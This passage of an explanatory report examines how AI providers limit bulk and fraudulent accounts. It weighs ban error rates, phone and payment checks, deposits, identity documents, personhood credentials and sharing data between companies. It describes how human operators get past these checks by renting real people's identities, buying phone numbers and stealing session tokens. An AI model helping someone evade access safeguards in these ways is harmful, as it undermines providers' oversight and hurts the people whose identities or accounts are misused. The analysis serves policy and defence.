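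The true number of wrong bans could be far from 42,000. Only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed in early 2026. If the other bans were wrong at the same rate as Anthropic overturned appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That estimate is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than someone who opens accounts in bulk. But 42,000 may be too low, because some innocent people give up and a rejected appeal doesn't prove that the ban was correct.

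An audit would be more informative. If independent reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans and found 20 to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, give or take about one percentage point. The sample would have to include bans that nobody appealed. Measuring errors in linking would require a separate sample of linked accounts.

Banned users also need to know what to contest. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs users to a form that they can open only by logging in to the banned account. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a letter that cited "a large number of signals" without naming the violation. A student who doesn't know that the signal was a shared address can't explain that it belongs to a university. A provider could disclose the type of link, such as a card or a network, without revealing its thresholds.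 This would still help a dishonest operator somewhat, but much less than a full explanation would.

### Phone numbers, cards and deposits

Linking accounts would matter less if new ones were hard to open, because an operator would have fewer accounts and fewer retries. Phone checks are among the cheapest ways to make opening accounts harder. OpenAI allows three verifications per phone number for accounts creating their first API key (*How many times can I use the same phone number*). An operator would therefore need 1,667 numbers for 5,000 such accounts.

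A phone check proves only that someone could receive a message at that number. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes businesses that supply numbers for passing these checks. A payment card likewise proves that someone can pay, but it doesn't show who will use the account.

A provider could also hold a $100 deposit from each new account, return it after a period of good conduct and keep it if the account broke the rules. If an account lasted ten days, losing the deposit would add about 1.2 cents to the cost of each exchange at 850 exchanges a day, the average at Alibaba's peak, and $1.67 at six a day, about Moonshot's average. A deposit therefore penalises operators who spread their work thinly across accounts, which makes the accounts hard to link. But it would also exclude people who can't spare $100, take $100 from anyone banned by mistake, and give the provider money for banning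 people.

Okta recommends passkeys, which replace a password with a cryptographic key stored on a device, and says it has not seen them in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks. But Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters have little reason to use passkeys while most services accept an email address. A passkey proves that someone holds a key, but not that they have only one account. Each account normally has its own key, so passkeys don't reveal that two accounts have the same owner.

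### Identity documents

Document checks are stricter. In *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI asks for a physical government document, sometimes with a selfie, and lets each person verify only one account or organisation. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported an earlier, looser limit of one new organisation per document every 90 days, or about four a year. OpenAI may also check a business against official registration or tax records.

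Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check for some users, run by the company Persona, but states no limit on how many accounts can use the same document. Without a limit, or at least a comparison of documents across accounts, the check identifies the person behind each account but doesn't restrict how many accounts that person can open.

Even a strict limit applies to the person who passes the check, and someone else may use the account afterwards. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) relays a viral story about a Chinese trader who claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle to pay Indonesian villagers to pass Claude's checks. Nobody has independently confirmed the deals. The evidence that a market exists is better, because the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for accounts registered to Indonesians, at 350 to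 2,400 yuan depending on the subscription. At those prices, 5,000 accounts would cost between 1.75 million and 12 million yuan, if sellers could find enough people.

Russia has a similar trade. Antipov (2026), in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается*, reports that middlemen look for Tajik, Kyrgyz and Uzbek citizens on building sites and charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles for a completed identity check.

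Better forgery detection does not stop people from passing an identity check for someone else, because the document is real and its owner is present. Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies it had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, across many industries. According to Antipov, 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated images. The figures exclude successful fraud, so they don't measure how many people pass a check for someone else.

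Criminals can also take over an account after its owner has passed every check. Kirk examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and found thousands of valid session tokens for large technology and AI companies. These tokens keep a user logged in, so a thief who copies one can skip the password and any second login step. The provider then sees a verified customer whose behaviour has changed, and banning the account would penalise the victim.

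Document checks create their own errors. Meduza reports complaints from people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports, including one who lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic's published policy restricts access by location, not citizenship, and the company had not commented. If the complaints are accurate, the check may have treated a passport as evidence of where its holder lives.

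### Personhood credentials and agent identifiers

A personhood credential is a proposed alternative that would limit accounts without revealing names. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and has no earlier credential, then gives them a secret digital key. For each service, the person's device calculates a pseudonym:

pseudonym = *F*(secret key, name of service)

The function *F* always gives the same result for the same inputs, so a provider could see that one person had opened a second account. A different service would receive an unrelated pseudonym, so the two companies could not use the pseudonyms to track the person across their services. A cryptographic proof would confirm that the pseudonym came from a valid credential without revealing the key.

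Such a credential proves that its holder passed the issuer's check once. People could still rent out their credentials, as the Indonesian villagers allegedly did with their documents, and someone with credentials from three issuers might count as three people. The one-person limit would also make a wrong ban harder to escape, because the innocent person could not open another account under a new pseudonym. This makes a good appeal process more important.

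A signed agent identifier could connect each agent's requests to a verified organisation that is responsible for them. Limiting each person to one agent would make little sense, because an operator may legitimately run hundreds. The signature would prove that someone with the organisation's key had approved the agent, but that person could be a thief who was signing new agents with a stolen key. It also wouldn't prove that the agent was behaving as intended.

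The user identifiers that OpenAI recommends carry no such signature, so they help most when an honest developer has a dishonest user. A relay could attach a new identifier to every request or give all its customers the same one.

### Sharing indicators between companies

An operator banned by one provider can move to another. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, and US agencies have advised companies to compare their records. But a warning doesn't guarantee action. When Okta, which was investigating relays, reported one to the internet company Cloudflare, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one of the relay's sites but declined to act on another.

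The loss of privacy depends on what companies share. A relay's server address or a repeated prompt template may reveal little about any individual, but an email address or passport number identifies one. Hashing the details, which turns each one into a fixed code, gives limited protection. Only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers are possible, so a company that knows the method can calculate the code for every number and look for matches. More advanced cryptography can let two companies find the customers they have in common without exchanging the rest of their lists.

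The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally treats such codes as personal data when a company can match them to people. A company needs a legal basis for sharing them and must correct mistakes. The law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Anthropic promises to share identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners, except where the law requires disclosure. Sharing a blacklist of passport holders would appear to break that promise, while sharing a list of relay servers would not.

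Sharing indicators between companies can also make weak evidence look stronger. Suppose one company wrongly flags an account, a second bans the same customer because of the flag, and the first then treats that ban as confirmation and bans the customer too. Companies could prevent this by recording where each indicator came from and giving it an expiry date.

AI companies compete with one another and with some of the customers they might exclude. An agreement among rivals to refuse a customer can be an illegal boycott under competition law. The risk is greatest in distillation cases, where the accused customer may be developing a competing model. Companies would be safer sharing narrow technical facts, such as a relay's addresses, and each deciding independently whether to ban anyone. They don't need to exchange a customer's prices or sales volumes.

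### The dispute over identification

Anthropic introduces its identity checks by saying that "being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." Supporters argue that a ban has little effect if its target can return under a new name within minutes. Identification could also help honest customers, because a provider that knows who they are has less need to guess from shared addresses or similar prompts.

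Legal restrictions strengthen the case for identity checks. In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its models. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone (*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A provider that knew each user's nationality could have kept serving Americans. Opponents can reply that verified identities would have made it practical to exclude people for their citizenship alone.

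Developers who oppose the checks also worry about what happens to the data. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* predicts that biometric data will be sold if a verification company goes bankrupt, or exposed if someone hacks it. Anthropic says that Persona encrypts the images and that Anthropic keeps no copies on its own systems. Without those copies, there are fewer places where a leak could occur, but Persona still holds the documents.

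Governments can also request account data. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic lists 20 government requests for information other than conversations, covering 55 accounts, and says it provided data in response to seven. Those numbers are small, but a verified identity would make it easier for a government to connect an account to a journalist or dissident.

Others object to how companies make decisions. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* is a complaint about passing the document check and still being refused, with no explanation or second attempt. OpenAI says its staff cannot override a result, but some users may be able to retry or appeal, and rejected users keep their existing access. This protects current customers if a check fails because of a blurred photograph, but it doesn't help a developer whose product needs the restricted model.

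The evidence on rented identities weakens the case for checking everyone's identity. Document checks raise an operator's costs, but a large laboratory could probably pay them, while an honest person without an accepted document has no lawful way around the checks. A better compromise is to leave low-volume access open and require verification for high limits or especially dangerous abilities. If unverified accounts were limited to 50 exchanges a day, an operator would need 60,000 accounts to match Alibaba's peak of about 3 million exchanges a day. The cap would not stop someone who needs only four answers from four accounts. To prevent that, a provider has to restrict the dangerous ability itself.
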